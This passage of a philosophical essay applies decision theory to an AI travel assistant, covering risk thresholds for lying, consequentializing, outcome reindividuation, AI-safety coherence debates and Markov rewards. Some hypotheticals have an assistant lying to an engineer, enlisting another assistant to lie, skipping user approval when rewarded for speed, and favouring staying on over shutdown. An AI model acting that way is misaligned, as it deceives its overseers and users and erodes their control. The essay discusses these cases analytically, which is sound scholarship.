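- Any risk of breaking the ban rules an action out. Almost every action carries some risk, so this forbids nearly everything. Anything you do today might break a promise you have forgotten.
- Only certainty rules an action out. Almost nothing is certain, so the ban hardly ever applies.
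- A risk above some threshold rules an action out. Two actions can then each be permissible, whether or not the person performs the other, even though performing both is forbidden.

Suppose the threshold is 1%, and each of two messages has an independent 0.9% chance of containing a lie. Each message is under the threshold, but the chance that at least one contains a lie is about 1.8%. For a thousand such messages, it is above 99.9%. Huemer makes the same point about courts. A legal system that convicts people on anything less than absolute proof will almost certainly punish some innocent people, so someone who thinks it is always wrong to knowingly punish the innocent may have to reject the whole system.

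Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, says it is notoriously hard to find a value function that fits such preferences about risk. If a benefit can outweigh a small risk, it seems a larger benefit should outweigh a larger risk.

That reasoning assumes that benefits can keep growing. Suppose instead that no benefit from a booking is worth more than $B$, and that the penalty for a lie is $c$. An action with benefit $g$ and a probability $p$ of a lie is worth taking only if $g > pc$. Since $g$ is never more than $B$, no benefit can justify a probability of a lie of $B/c$ or more.

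An ordinary utility function can act like a ban on lying when the risk of lying is above a threshold. If the best possible booking adds 1 to utility and a lie subtracts 100, no booking justifies a 1% risk of lying. If a lie subtracts only 1, a booking worth close enough to 1 can justify any risk short of certainty. Only a demand for zero risk requires an infinite penalty and violates continuity.

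This also changes the case of the two messages. Suppose each message by itself would bring a benefit of 0.95, and its risk would subtract 0.9. Sending one is then worthwhile. But both benefits count towards the same limit, so sending both brings a benefit of at most 1, while the risks subtract 1.8. The assistant should send only one. Whether the second message is permissible depends on whether the assistant has sent the first, so Huemer's paradox doesn't arise.

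The drawback is that benefits must be limited. This is easy to accept for a travel booking, because there is a limit to how good a trip can be, but much harder to accept for a rescue service, where saving many more people would add almost nothing once enough had been saved.

Some bans can also avoid risk by applying to things the agent can check. Huemer considers a defence that forbids only intended harm, on the theory that people can be certain of their own intentions, but Smith and Jackson doubt that they can. For software, the order of its own actions is a better candidate than intentions. A program can check whether it has sent a question before it sends a payment, and a rule against sending the payment first forbids very little else. A program can't check in the same way whether it is following a rule against deceiving anyone, because whether a message deceives depends on the facts and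 on how the reader interprets it.

### One lie to prevent two

A finite penalty can also favor telling one lie to prevent others, which someone who believes in a ban may find hard to accept. If the function subtracts 100 for every lie that anyone tells, and the assistant can prevent two lies by telling one, it should lie, because the function then subtracts 100 instead of 200. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives a similar example about promises. Most people think it would be wrong for Abe to break a promise even if this stopped Bert and Carl from breaking theirs, although two broken promises are presumably worse than one.

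The usual reply is that Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he should rank the outcome in which he keeps his promise above the one in which Bert and Carl keep theirs, even if a bystander shouldn't. The developer can similarly penalise only the lies that this assistant tells. For one user with one assistant, who told a lie is a fact about the history, so a single utility function can include it.

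A developer with two assistants must either give both the same utility function, which counts all their lies, or give each a separate function that counts only that assistant's lies. With a shared function, either assistant will lie once to stop the other from lying twice. With separate functions, neither will do that, but each will be indifferent to the other's lies. The first assistant could even ask the second to lie on its behalf, unless the developer counts that request as a lie too.

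A utility function that penalizes only the assistant's own lies can still favor telling one lie to prevent others. Suppose the assistant knows that a fault will make it send two false confirmations tomorrow, and that it can get the fault repaired only by lying to an engineer today. The function favors lying to the engineer, because that results in one lie instead of two.

The developer could instead subtract a fixed amount if the assistant ever lies, however often. Lying today would then cost as much as lying tomorrow, but after the first lie all the others would be free. Or the function could penalise only the lie that the assistant is about to tell. The assistant would refuse to lie to the engineer today, but tomorrow's function would rank the same histories differently, so no single function over histories would represent what it does. (*Consequentializing and Its Consequences* accordingly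 describes a method that makes value relative to times as well as to agents.)

The user may not want to rank the histories this way. They may well prefer a history with one lie to a history with two, but still want the assistant to refuse to tell one lie to prevent two. Their ban is then an instruction about what to do at each moment, and a filter on the available actions expresses it better than a penalty does. In Sen's model of self-imposed rules, a person first narrows the menu to the options the rules permit, then chooses among those by preference. If the rules never permit lying to the engineer, it doesn't matter how many later lies that would prevent.

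### Can every moral rule become a ranking of outcomes?

Philosophers have a general version of this question. Consequentialists hold that an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. In 1993, James Dreier suggested that we can restate almost any moral theory in this form by including in the outcome whatever features of an action are relevant under the theory. For example, if a theory forbids breaking promises, we count a broken promise as a bad consequence. Douglas Portmore and others developed this idea, called consequentializing.

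In its most mechanical form, the method ranks the outcome of every act that a theory permits above the outcome of every available act that it forbids. The resulting ranking should then give the same verdicts as the original theory. But this works only if the verdicts fit together in the way a ranking requires. Brown proves exactly when they do, for choices among finitely many possible worlds. A theory's permissible options are always the best ones on exactly one complete ranking of worlds if and only if the theory satisfies three conditions:

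- Agent neutrality: which worlds it is permissible to choose doesn't depend on who is choosing.
- No moral dilemmas: every set of options contains at least one permissible option.
- Dominance: if x is permissible and y is not when both are available, then y is never permissible when x is available.

The ranking comes from choices between pairs of worlds. One world is at least as good as another if choosing it is permissible when the other is the only alternative. The three conditions guarantee that these comparisons are transitive and that they correctly determine which worlds are permissible to choose from larger sets.

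Sen's examples violate two of these conditions if we describe outcomes only by their end results. The first violates agent neutrality because the host may put the guest in the best chair, but the guest may not take it. The second violates dominance because it is fine to take an apple but not the only mango, yet taking that same mango becomes fine when there is another in the basket.

Moral theories can violate dominance in other ways. Brown's example is a theory that permits any option with at least 80% as much total well-being as the best one available. If the options have 100, 80 and 120 units of well-being, the option with 80 is wrong because it has less than 96, which is 80% of 120. If we replace the option with 120 by one with 60, the option with 80 becomes permissible, although the option with 100 is still available. A user who tells the assistant that "anything nearly as good as the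 best will do" gives it such a rule.

An assistant with several absolute rules can face moral dilemmas. Suppose the user forbids it to buy a plane ticket without asking, and also forbids it to let a booking deadline pass. If the deadline is in five minutes and the user's phone is off, every option breaks a rule. A filter would remove every option, and a utility function can't rank every option in a finite list below some other option. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dreier thinks that moral theories with such dilemmas are implausible, while Martin Peterson suggests a cyclic ranking, in which each option is worse than some other. No utility function can represent a cycle, so a developer would do better to ask the user which rule matters more.

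Defenders of consequentializing can answer the other two objections by allowing more rankings. To handle duties that differ between people, they rank outcomes separately for each person. Brown replies that there is then no single thing that everyone ought to maximise, and that many ways of combining the separate rankings into one fit the theory equally well. Brown's reply matters to whether consequentialism is true, but it matters less to a developer, who needs only one function that gives the right answers and already accepts that many scales work equally well.

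Some theories use two rankings to allow for cases where the best option isn't compulsory. Suppose you can take your last aspirin for your severe headache or give it to a stranger with a mild one. Taking it yourself is better overall, but giving it away is better for everyone else. A theory that forbids an act only if some alternative is better on both rankings permits either choice. The two utility functions for a user with preferential gaps have the same structure. Brown doesn't count this kind of theory as consequentialist because it violates dominance, but the encyclopedia does, so part of the disagreement is about what "consequentialism" means.

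Brown also makes an assumption that raises a problem similar to the one with Savage's acts. For agent neutrality to rule anything out, different people must be able to face the same possible worlds, including worlds that some of them could never bring about. He concedes that the condition rules nothing out if we consider only realistic choices and no two people can choose the same world. Describing outcomes in enough detail has the same effect, since only the guest can choose "the guest took the best chair". This is one form of the worry that more detailed outcomes make consistency trivial to satisfy.

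Many philosophers also object that a ranking can give the right verdicts for the wrong reasons. Suppose the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. A ranking can forbid the killing by having you prefer not to be a killer yourself, but Christopher Howard argues that the real reason not to kill lies in the value of the person you would kill. Portmore replies that the victim's value can itself explain why you ought to have that preference. The explanation matters even to a developer who only cares how the assistant behaves, because it affects how to extend a rule to new cases. For example, if the user objects to lies because of what they do to the people who hear them, the assistant shouldn't get another program to lie for it, but a user who only wants to avoid being responsible may have no objection.

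Some philosophers consequentialize a theory without believing the result, so that they can apply decision theory to it. Seth Lazar does this to work out what his own non-consequentialist view implies when people have imperfect information. His aim is the closest to a developer's, but verdicts about cases where the outcomes are certain only rank those outcomes. "Never lie" and "always ask before buying a plane ticket" don't determine how much risk of lying is acceptable in order to ask the user a question, so the developer would still have to ask the user about gambles.

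## If actions and histories count, does consistency still rule anything out?

Several people's choices looked inconsistent until we described the outcomes in more detail. Emily's choice to keep her red mug made sense once the outcome of trading it included giving up her own mug, and Sen's garden-party guest made sense once the outcome of sitting in the best chair included taking it. But if we can add any detail we like, every set of preferences will count as consistent.

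### Maurice's holidays

The philosopher John Broome raised this problem in 1991 with the example of Maurice, who makes three choices:

- Between home and Rome, he stays at home, because visiting cities bores him.
- Between Rome and mountaineering, he goes to Rome, because mountaineering frightens him.
- Between mountaineering and home, he goes mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly. (He thinks that choosing Rome over the mountains looks cultured, so cowardice doesn't come into that choice.)

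If the outcomes are just home, Rome and mountaineering, his preferences form a cycle. But Maurice doesn't think of staying at home as one outcome. Write $H_R$ for staying at home when the alternative was Rome, and $H_M$ for staying at home when the alternative was mountaineering. Then he has the ranking

$$H_R ≻ \text{Rome} ≻ \text{mountaineering} ≻ H_M,$$

which contains no cycle. Philosophers call this move reindividuation, because it changes the individuation of outcomes (the decision about which differences make two outcomes distinct).

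Maurice's explanation is reasonable, but splitting outcomes also removes cycles for people whose explanations aren't. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, describes Herb, an investor who wants only the highest return on his money. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer, but likes it when the alternative is Renault. His cycle disappears if we treat buying Fiat over Volkswagen and buying Fiat over Renault as different outcomes.

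The move works for any cycle. Transitivity constrains someone's choices only when the same outcome appears in more than one comparison. If we label every option with its alternative, Herb's three choices involve six different outcomes, so transitivity doesn't constrain them. A utility function that assigns 1 to each outcome he picks and 0 to each outcome he turns down fits all his choices.

### Which differences can count?

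Broome suggested two ways to prevent this. Under his principle of individuation, two outcomes are distinct only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Under his requirement of indifference, we can distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, but people must be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in such a way. If the other shares on offer are no reason for Herb to prefer one purchase of Fiat to another, either rule would make those purchases equally good. That would bring back his cycle, in which he prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat.

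Maurice's preferences might count as consistent under Broome's rules. If turning down the mountains really is cowardly, then staying at home is worse when the mountains are the alternative, and the rules allow him to treat that as a different outcome.

Broome used the problem to attack moderate Humeanism, which holds that no preference is irrational by itself, though several preferences can be inconsistent with one another. David Hume wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. A moderate Humean can't adopt either of Broome's rules, because both condemn some preferences by themselves. They forbid Herb from preferring one purchase of Fiat to the other, however well that preference fits with the rest. Broome concluded that moderate Humeans must either allow people any pattern of choices or stop being Humeans.

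Developers have a practical reason to be moderate Humeans about users, because an assistant should serve a user's preferences even when the developer finds them strange. They would also have trouble listing the reasons Broome would accept. In one of Filipović's variations, Maurice would spend his day at home watching a documentary about mountains and feel silly because he had turned down a trip to the mountains. If cowardice is a good enough reason to distinguish two days at home, perhaps feeling silly is too. That depends on whether the feeling makes the day at home worse in the relevant sense, which in turn depends on whether Maurice can rationally care about the feeling. But this is what Broome's rules were meant to determine.

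### Comparisons nobody will ever face

In 1996 Dreier, who had suggested consequentializing three years earlier, offered moderate Humeans another solution. Maurice can never choose between mountaineering and $H_R$ (staying at home when the alternative is Rome), because the alternative would then be mountaineering. But he can imagine a day at home that involves no cowardice and compare that with mountaineering. He prefers $H_R$ to Rome and Rome to mountaineering, so transitivity requires him to prefer $H_R$ to mountaineering. If he still prefers mountaineering, his preferences are inconsistent despite the relabelling. Dreier would also call them irrational if Maurice hadn't noticed the cycle, or had noticed it but didn't care what the alternative to staying at home was.

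This gives transitivity something to rule out. If we label every option with its alternative, there are six outcomes and fifteen pairs. Maurice can face only three of those pairs, but a complete and transitive ranking has to cover the other twelve too. The drawback is that he must have preferences about situations that can't arise. Savage's theory has the same drawback, since a user may have to consider getting an answer from a phone that is off.

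In *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, Mamou (2018) objects that sensible people can fail Dreier's test. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city even more. But she prefers home to Rome because going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Nothing in this story suggests she would prefer $H_R$ to mountaineering, yet her preferences seem just as reasonable as Maurice's.

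However, Mauricette fails only because we split the wrong outcome. What matters to her is whether she is homesick in Rome, so her ranking is Rome without homesickness, mountaineering, home, and Rome with homesickness. Transitivity then requires a hypothetical preference for Rome without homesickness over staying at home, which she presumably has. Mamou considers a similar amendment, in which people check all such comparisons, but thinks it demands too much of them and still doesn't explain where such preferences come from.

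Filipović makes the opposite objection, that Herb can pass the test. Herb may well prefer "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" to Volkswagen, and have all the other hypothetical preferences he needs. Filipović finds it implausible that having these preferences makes his circular choices rational.

I don't think this example is as damaging as it looks, because it combines two versions of Herb.

If he wants only the highest return, Fiat shares are equally good for him whatever else is on offer, because they earn the same amount. His preferences are then cyclic again, and this follows from his own aim, without any outside rule about which reasons are acceptable. If he also cares what else is on offer, he has a second aim, and his preferences are peculiar but not inconsistent.

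### What belongs in the description

Philip Pettit argued in 1991 that decision theory can't settle this by itself. People want outcomes because of the properties those outcomes have. John may want to go to the cinema because he likes films, and not want to go because the same evening out would disappoint his mother. Pettit concluded that the theory depends on an account of which outcomes are the same, which should come from our everyday understanding of what moves people. Such an account helps with John's case, but it doesn't exclude much, because "on offer alongside Volkswagen" is also a property, and it moves Herb.

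Mamou agrees that the theory is incomplete but thinks moderate Humeans can accept that. On his view, a decision problem comes with an implicit claim that its description includes everything the person cares about. Maurice can't make that claim for both the list with one "home" and the list with two. His preferences are irrational if the first list is complete, but not if the second is. Decision theory doesn't determine which list is right, so Mamou proposes a separate theory of representation to do that.

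Mamou applies the same idea to an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which a disease is expected to kill 600 people. Most people prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving all 600. But most also prefer a one-third chance that nobody dies to the certainty that 400 die. The two choices involve the same numbers of deaths with the same probabilities, so the usual conclusion is that people are inconsistent. Mamou points out that this conclusion assumes people care only about how many live and die.

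The problem remains if we switch to Jeffrey's theory, which ranks propositions. Suppose Maurice assigns a desirability of 10 to staying at home without cowardice, 0 to staying at home with cowardice, 6 to Rome and 4 to mountaineering. If he thinks the two kinds of day at home are equally likely, "staying at home" has a desirability of 5, between Rome and mountaineering, and there is no cycle. But when someone offers him a choice between home and the mountains, he knows which kind he would get. Mamou concludes that we still have to ask whether the offer was "home" or "home, with cowardice".

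Filipović replies that Mamou's assumption by itself allows Herb's distinction, because Herb cares a great deal about what else is on offer. A theory could exclude the distinction only by overriding what matters to Herb, and then the theory would be solving the problem, not the assumption.

Filipović proposes counting as outcomes only things that people can choose or exchange whatever the alternatives are. "Home" is then one outcome, so Maurice's preferences form a cycle. Filipović accepts that they can still be rational, and gives up transitivity as a universal requirement. Maurice could choose sensibly by a different rule, such as taking the first acceptable option. The proposal keeps transitivity from becoming empty, but an assistant working for Maurice would have no utility function over his trips.

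One of Filipović's reasons is that relabelling doesn't protect Maurice from a money pump. Maurice starts with a mountaineering trip and pays a trader to swap it for a trip to Rome, then pays again to stay at home. The trader then offers him the mountains again, and he pays a third time to avoid being a coward. Broome thought this was unfair, as if someone had stolen Maurice's shirt and sold it back to him, because the last offer turned a pleasant day at home into a cowardly one. Filipović answers that the trader used no information that Maurice lacked.

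Comparing whole histories, Maurice would presumably rather keep the mountaineering trip and pay nothing than pay three fees to get it back. If he foresees the offers, he can refuse the first one. Taking his history into account justifies the loss only if he values something about the extra trades enough to pay for them.

### Any behaviour maximises something

The same problem came up in AI safety, in the debate about whether capable systems will act like expected utility maximisers. Shah pointed out that every system already does, if its utility function can depend on histories. For any policy, define

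$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after history } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The policy earns the maximum of 1 at every step. This works for a robot that only twitches and for a travel assistant that rebooks the same trip in a circle until the user's money runs out.

In the comments on Shah's argument, a researcher who had co-written an earlier paper with the same construction added the technical correction that an agent that departs from the policy must also get 0 at every later step. Suppose an assistant's policy is to pay for the ticket immediately, which ends the session, but to wait ten steps for a reply if it has already sent a message. Paying immediately earns 1 in total. Sending a message earns 0, but the ten steps of waiting then earn 1 each, so departing from the policy scores higher under Shah's function. With the correction,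 sending the message earns 0 in total, so following the policy is best. Shah replied that he had assumed an agent that never stops, for which he thought either version would work.

Histories have the same effect as the labels on Herb's shares. Each history includes the choices that led to it, so choices on different branches never share an outcome, and the agent's choices on one branch can't conflict with its choices on another.

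Although this shows that behaviour can't be inconsistent, a user's preferences still can be, because the user can answer questions about lotteries over the same few histories. The travel user's earlier answers about gambles, for example, commit them to preferring TA to an even chance of TN or PN. If they preferred the even chance, they would be inconsistent, even though every outcome is a complete history. They could avoid the inconsistency only by naming some further difference that matters to them, such as how the chances arise.

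### Three trips for $50 each

In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Ngo (2019) sets out two ways to apply coherence to an agent's behaviour over time. In the first, outcomes are world states, and an agent is coherent if we can give each state a fixed value such that the agent always takes the action with the highest expected total value from then on. In the second, outcomes are whole histories, and by Shah's argument no series of choices is incoherent.

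In Ngo's example, an agent pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are histories, the agent may just like round trips. If outcomes are states, its behaviour is incoherent, as long as it could have stayed put for free each time. To see why, let $V$ be the value of being in a city, including whatever the agent can do from there, and let $c$ be the value of $50.

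1. Going to San Jose requires $V(\text{San Jose}) - c \ge V(\text{San Francisco})$.
2. Going on to Berkeley requires $V(\text{Berkeley}) - c \ge V(\text{San Jose})$.
3. Going back requires $V(\text{San Francisco}) - c \ge V(\text{Berkeley})$.

Adding the three lines gives $-3c \ge 0$, which is impossible if $50 is worth anything to the agent.

Ngo finds three problems with defining preferences over states. One is that no coherence theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time, although Ngo accepts that a very capable agent probably would. Another is that many ordinary goals depend on more than one moment, such as a musician's wish to play a whole song and not just its last note.

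The third problem is that the agent never returns to exactly the same state. It comes back to San Francisco slightly older and with new memories. If the state includes those changes, the first and third lines refer to different states, and the contradiction disappears.

If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we usually take that as evidence of inconsistency, even though only the second offer could leave them with both an ice cream and a memory of refusing one. But no coherence condition forbids an agent from caring enormously about that memory, or about the exact pattern of static on a television.

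Leaving memories out altogether doesn't work either. A travel assistant may open an airline's website, find that the fares are too high and go back to the train booking it started with. If we ignored what it had learned, this sensible check would look like going in a circle for no reason.

So Ngo thinks the claim that advanced agents will look coherent is non-trivial only if we sort outcomes by the features that people consider important. (He later wrote that he was no longer confident that his two definitions were useful, but that he stood by the broad argument.)

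Even with a fixed list of states, consistency rules nothing out if the agent is indifferent between all of them. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* uses a setting where only the final state has value. If every final state has the same value, every policy is optimal, including one that goes round in circles.

### Training on results

Yudkowsky later replied that Shah had missed how the argument works in practice. When developers train a system by reinforcement learning, they usually score the results of its actions. A policy that keeps returning to where it started wastes time and resources, so it scores lower and training tends to remove it. He thinks evolution similarly explains why most animals behave in daily life as if they had ranked desires.

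Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, answered that this adds the premise that developers will train systems on long tasks and grade them by results, and that the systems will come to care mainly about outcomes. He considers this a reasonable prediction about developers and training, but coherence theorems don't prove it.

Byrnes gives the example of a class of teenagers playing a pretend stock market. They don't care how much pretend money they end up with and trade only to make the prices show their favourite numbers, so they leave obvious profits for others to take. A critic replied that these teenagers would soon run out of money, and traders who behave coherently would come to dominate the market. That is true when losing money also means losing influence. Byrnes's point is that people working on AI still dispute whether a system will care almost exclusively about future outcomes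 in the first place.

A commenter on Byrnes's post *Foom and Doom 2* says nobody claims that AI systems or rational people can care only about the distant future. The commenter considers caring only about future consequences a simplification that works well in some cases, such as when value adds up over time, so the future matters more than the present.

Yudkowsky's reply supports only part of what the travel user wants. If the developer grades the assistant on the final ticket and the money left over, training will discourage circular rebooking because of the fees. But PA and PN get the same grade, because they end with the same ticket at the same price. If the developer also rewards speed, PN gets the higher grade, and training will push the assistant to skip the question, which produces the history this user likes least.

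### Pressure, simplicity and counting

Grace accepts that if every possible behaviour counted as goal-directed, being goal-directed couldn't imply danger, because some behaviour is harmless. She argues for a pressure towards something narrower, namely acting similarly across situations and gathering resources, rather than behaving haphazardly in a way that happens to fit some exact history. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* similarly grants that coherence excludes no behaviour, but claims that a system that already has some goals is under some pressure to become more coherent.

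This needs a sense of "preference" that doesn't apply to everything. Grace suggests that having preferences may depend on tending to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. A critic objected that this still extracts preferences from behaviour, and so runs into Shah's argument again. The objection is right if any two circumstances can count as different, but if a system reaches the same destination from many starting points, its behaviour does have something in common across them, provided we can say what makes the destination the same.

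Simplicity is another way to separate real goals from trivial ones. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence Arguments Do Not Imply Goal Directed Behavior*, calls Shah's argument technically sound but thinks it misses a connection between coherence and behaviour that seems aimed at something. One possible connection is that Shah's function has to contain the entire policy, so anyone using it for prediction must already know what the agent will do. "Get the cheapest ticket that arrives by noon" is much shorter than a list of every click, and it predicts what the assistant will do on a new website.

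Simplicity isn't sufficient, though. A random number generator connected to a robot's motors is simple too, and it has no goal.

In 2021 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, made a statistical argument that most coherent preferences over certain kinds of outcome may favour the same actions, even though coherence doesn't force an agent to do anything in particular. Suppose an assistant either logs in or switches itself off, and then chooses one of three buttons. Each button buys a different ticket if the assistant has logged in, but does nothing if it is off.

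- There are four final states, and three of them require logging in. If we pick a strict ranking of the states at random, the best one requires logging in with probability 3/4.
- There are six histories, three for each first action. If we pick a strict ranking of the histories at random, the best one involves logging in with probability 1/2.

So learning that the assistant is coherent gives us some reason to expect it to stay on if it cares about final states, but none if it cares about histories of its actions. Turner drew the same contrast. The 3/4 figure also assumes that every ranking of states is equally likely, but developers don't choose or train preferences at random.

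### Listing the differences that matter

Before a developer can check whether a user's preferences are consistent, someone has to list the differences between outcomes that matter to the user. If the list is too short, reasonable preferences will look inconsistent. The travel user prefers PA to TN and TN to PN. To a developer who records only tickets, the user will seem to prefer the plane to the train and also the train to the plane.

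If the list of details that distinguish outcomes is too long, the user's answers can't conflict, but the developer also can't use them to predict later choices. For example, if the date, the weather and the wording of every message all make outcomes distinct, no booking ever repeats.

To decide whether something belongs on the list, the developer can check what it predicts. Suppose that a different user chooses the train over the plane, the plane over the coach, and the coach over the train. The coach is the cheapest and the plane the most expensive. When the developer asks about the apparent cycle, the user explains that paying more than the lowest fare on offer feels extravagant. Adding this feeling to the outcomes gives:

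| On offer | What the user takes | What the user turns down |
|---|---|---|
| Train and plane | Train | Plane, feeling extravagant |
| Plane and coach | Plane, feeling extravagant | Coach |
| Coach and train | Coach | Train, feeling extravagant |

The new ranking has no cycle, and it predicts a choice the user hasn't yet told anyone about. When all three tickets are on offer, both the train and the plane would feel extravagant. The ranking puts the extravagant plane above the coach, and the coach above the extravagant train. It therefore predicts that the user will choose the plane, although they would choose the train if the coach weren't available. If they choose anything else, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

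A label such as "train when the coach is the alternative" also removes the cycle, but we can't use it to predict a choice among all three options. Maurice's cowardice is more useful than Herb's labels because it lets us predict such a choice. If all three of his options are available, staying at home is cowardly, so he should go to Rome.

A user can pass this test while caring about extravagance, superstition or the colour of the train, whether or not the developer approves, as long as the same consideration applies wherever it comes up. But a user who adds a new consideration after every failed prediction can never be inconsistent, so a growing list of exceptions is a sign that no utility function will be much use.

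The developer should also record which differences the user says don't matter. If the user cares about fees but not about how many times the assistant changes a booking, Shah's function can make circular rebooking optimal only by treating the number of changes as something the user cares about.

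## When can preferences over whole histories be split into rewards for states and actions?

A short task can have billions of possible histories, so even a developer who knows the user's utility for every history rarely gives the agent all of those utilities. Developers usually give the agent a numerical reward after each step instead, and the agent tries to maximize the total. Such rewards can represent some preferences over histories but not others, often because the state leaves out information that the preferences depend on.

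### States, actions and rewards

The standard model is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability for each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on anything earlier. A Markov reward function $R(s,a)$ likewise assigns a number based only on the current state and action.

A discount $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The return of a history is the discounted total:

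$$G = R(s_0,a_0) + \gamma R(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2) + \ldots$$

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) explains that a reward function and a discount factor $\gamma$ together rank histories by their return, and lotteries over histories by their expected return. So the return is a utility function over histories, with the special form of a discounted sum of rewards. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now adds $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$ to the return.

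Rewards for states and actions make planning much easier. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, point out that these rewards, called Markov rewards, suit dynamic programming, a method that computes the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. The agent works out the best action in a state once, regardless of how it got there. With ten states and two actions, the developer needs 20 rewards, however long the task is. Rewards that depend on the whole history are harder to learn, because the number of histories grows exponentially with their length.

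Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed that maximising expected total reward can capture everything we mean by goals and purposes. This is called the reward hypothesis.

### Asking exactly once

Suppose the assistant books a return trip and makes two payments, one for each direction. Before each payment, it either asks the user (A) or doesn't (N). The user wants to approve the trip exactly once and doesn't mind when, so they like AN (ask, then don't) and NA equally and prefer both to AA and NN.

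A utility function that assigns 1 to AN and NA, and 0 to AA and NN, represents these preferences. But suppose the state at the second payment is the same whether or not the assistant asked before the first. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the rewards, possibly different, at the two payments.

1. AN ≻ AA requires $r_1(\text{A}) + \gamma r_2(\text{N}) > r_1(\text{A}) + \gamma r_2(\text{A})$, and therefore $r_2(\text{N}) > r_2(\text{A})$.
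2. NA ≻ NN requires $r_1(\text{N}) + \gamma r_2(\text{A}) > r_1(\text{N}) + \gamma r_2(\text{N})$, and therefore $r_2(\text{A}) > r_2(\text{N})$, which contradicts line 1.

So no reward based on the state, the action and the time can represent these preferences. (Setting $\gamma$ to 0 doesn't help, because AN and AA would then tie.)

The developer can fix this by adding one fact to the state, namely whether the assistant has already asked. The first payment gets no reward, and the second gets these:

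| State at the second payment | Asks | Doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Has already asked | 0 | 1 |
| Hasn't asked yet | 1 | 0 |

AN and NA now both have a return of $\gamma$, and the other two histories have a return of 0.

A developer might prefer to leave the state as it is and reward only one good plan. They could give 1 point for asking at the first payment and 1 for not asking at the second, which makes AN the best history. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that this always works for a single plan that picks one definite action in each state. But NA gets 0 points, although the user likes it just as much as AN. If a fault stops the assistant from sending its first question, it won't ask at the second payment either, and the user never approves the trip. Skalse and Abate similarly think a reward function should rank all policies correctly, because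 an agent in a complicated environment may never find the best one.

### How much does the state need to remember?

The user who cares about both tickets and questions has a similar problem. If the assistant can ask at one step and pays at the next, the state has to record whether it asked. The developer can then give the whole utility when the assistant pays: 1 for PA, 0.8 for TN, 0.6 for TA and 0 for PN.

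*Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* gives a harder example. An author wants their book to last, meaning it has at least one reader in each of the next 1,000 years. The state of the world in any one year may not show whether anyone read the book in earlier years.

Giving one point for every year with a reader doesn't match this goal. Without discounting, 999 years with a reader would score 999, while an even chance of 1,000 years or none would have an expected score of 500. An author who cares only about an unbroken run of 1,000 years prefers the gamble, because only the gamble has a chance of success.

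No other choice of yearly rewards works either, even if the run has to last only two years. If nobody reads the book in the first year, the author has already failed and doesn't care about the second, so a reader in the second year must earn the same reward as no reader. But if somebody reads it in the first year, a reader in the second must earn more than no reader.

The developer can fix this by adding a flag to the state that records whether the run is unbroken so far. If the state also includes the year, the developer can give a single reward at the end of year 1,000, provided the flag is still set. However, the flag has to be accurate, just as Ngo's musician wouldn't be satisfied with a false belief that they had played the whole song. A flag that the agent can set by itself would have the same weakness as the editable log entry.

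If the state includes the entire history, a reward function can represent any preferences that have a utility function. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* defines the reward for a step as the utility of the history through that step minus the utility of the history before it. But then the agent has to remember everything, and the developer again has to evaluate billions of histories.

*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) describes a more compact construction, which treats two histories as the same state if they end in the same original state and lead to the same preferences about what the agent should do next. For a user who wants exactly one question in 30 payments, the new state only has to record whether the assistant has asked never, once or more than once. Other preferences need far more memory, and Pitis notes that there can be infinitely many new states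 even when the number of original states is finite.

### The extra conditions

The four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions guarantee a utility for each history, but they don't make it a sum of rewards. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, work out what each of three further conditions adds:

| Extra condition | What it requires | Utility of a history |
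|---|---|---|
| None | | Any number |
| Memorylessness | What happened earlier never changes which of two futures is better | A reward for each step, plus a multiplier on everything after it |
| Additivity | What happened earlier never changes how much better one future is | The sum of the rewards |
| Path-obliviousness | Only the start and end states matter | A number for the end state minus a number for the start state |

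They give chess as an activity where only the final result matters, and gymnastics as one where the whole performance does.

The difference between memorylessness and additivity is easy to miss. Suppose the assistant first books a stay of one night or three, and then books a good room or a plain one. The user always prefers the good room, so the assistant doesn't need to remember the length of the stay to choose correctly. But a good room is worth 3 for the long stay and only 1 for the short one. Now compare two lotteries:

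- an even chance of a long stay in a good room or a short stay in a plain one
- an even chance of a long stay in a plain room or a short stay in a good one

Adding separate rewards for the stay and the room would make the two options equal. The user prefers the first because its room is worth 1.5 on average, while the second's is worth 0.5. We can represent this preference by giving the good room a reward of 3 and multiplying all rewards that follow the choice of a short stay by 1/3. The developer could also put the length of the stay in the state and use ordinary rewards.

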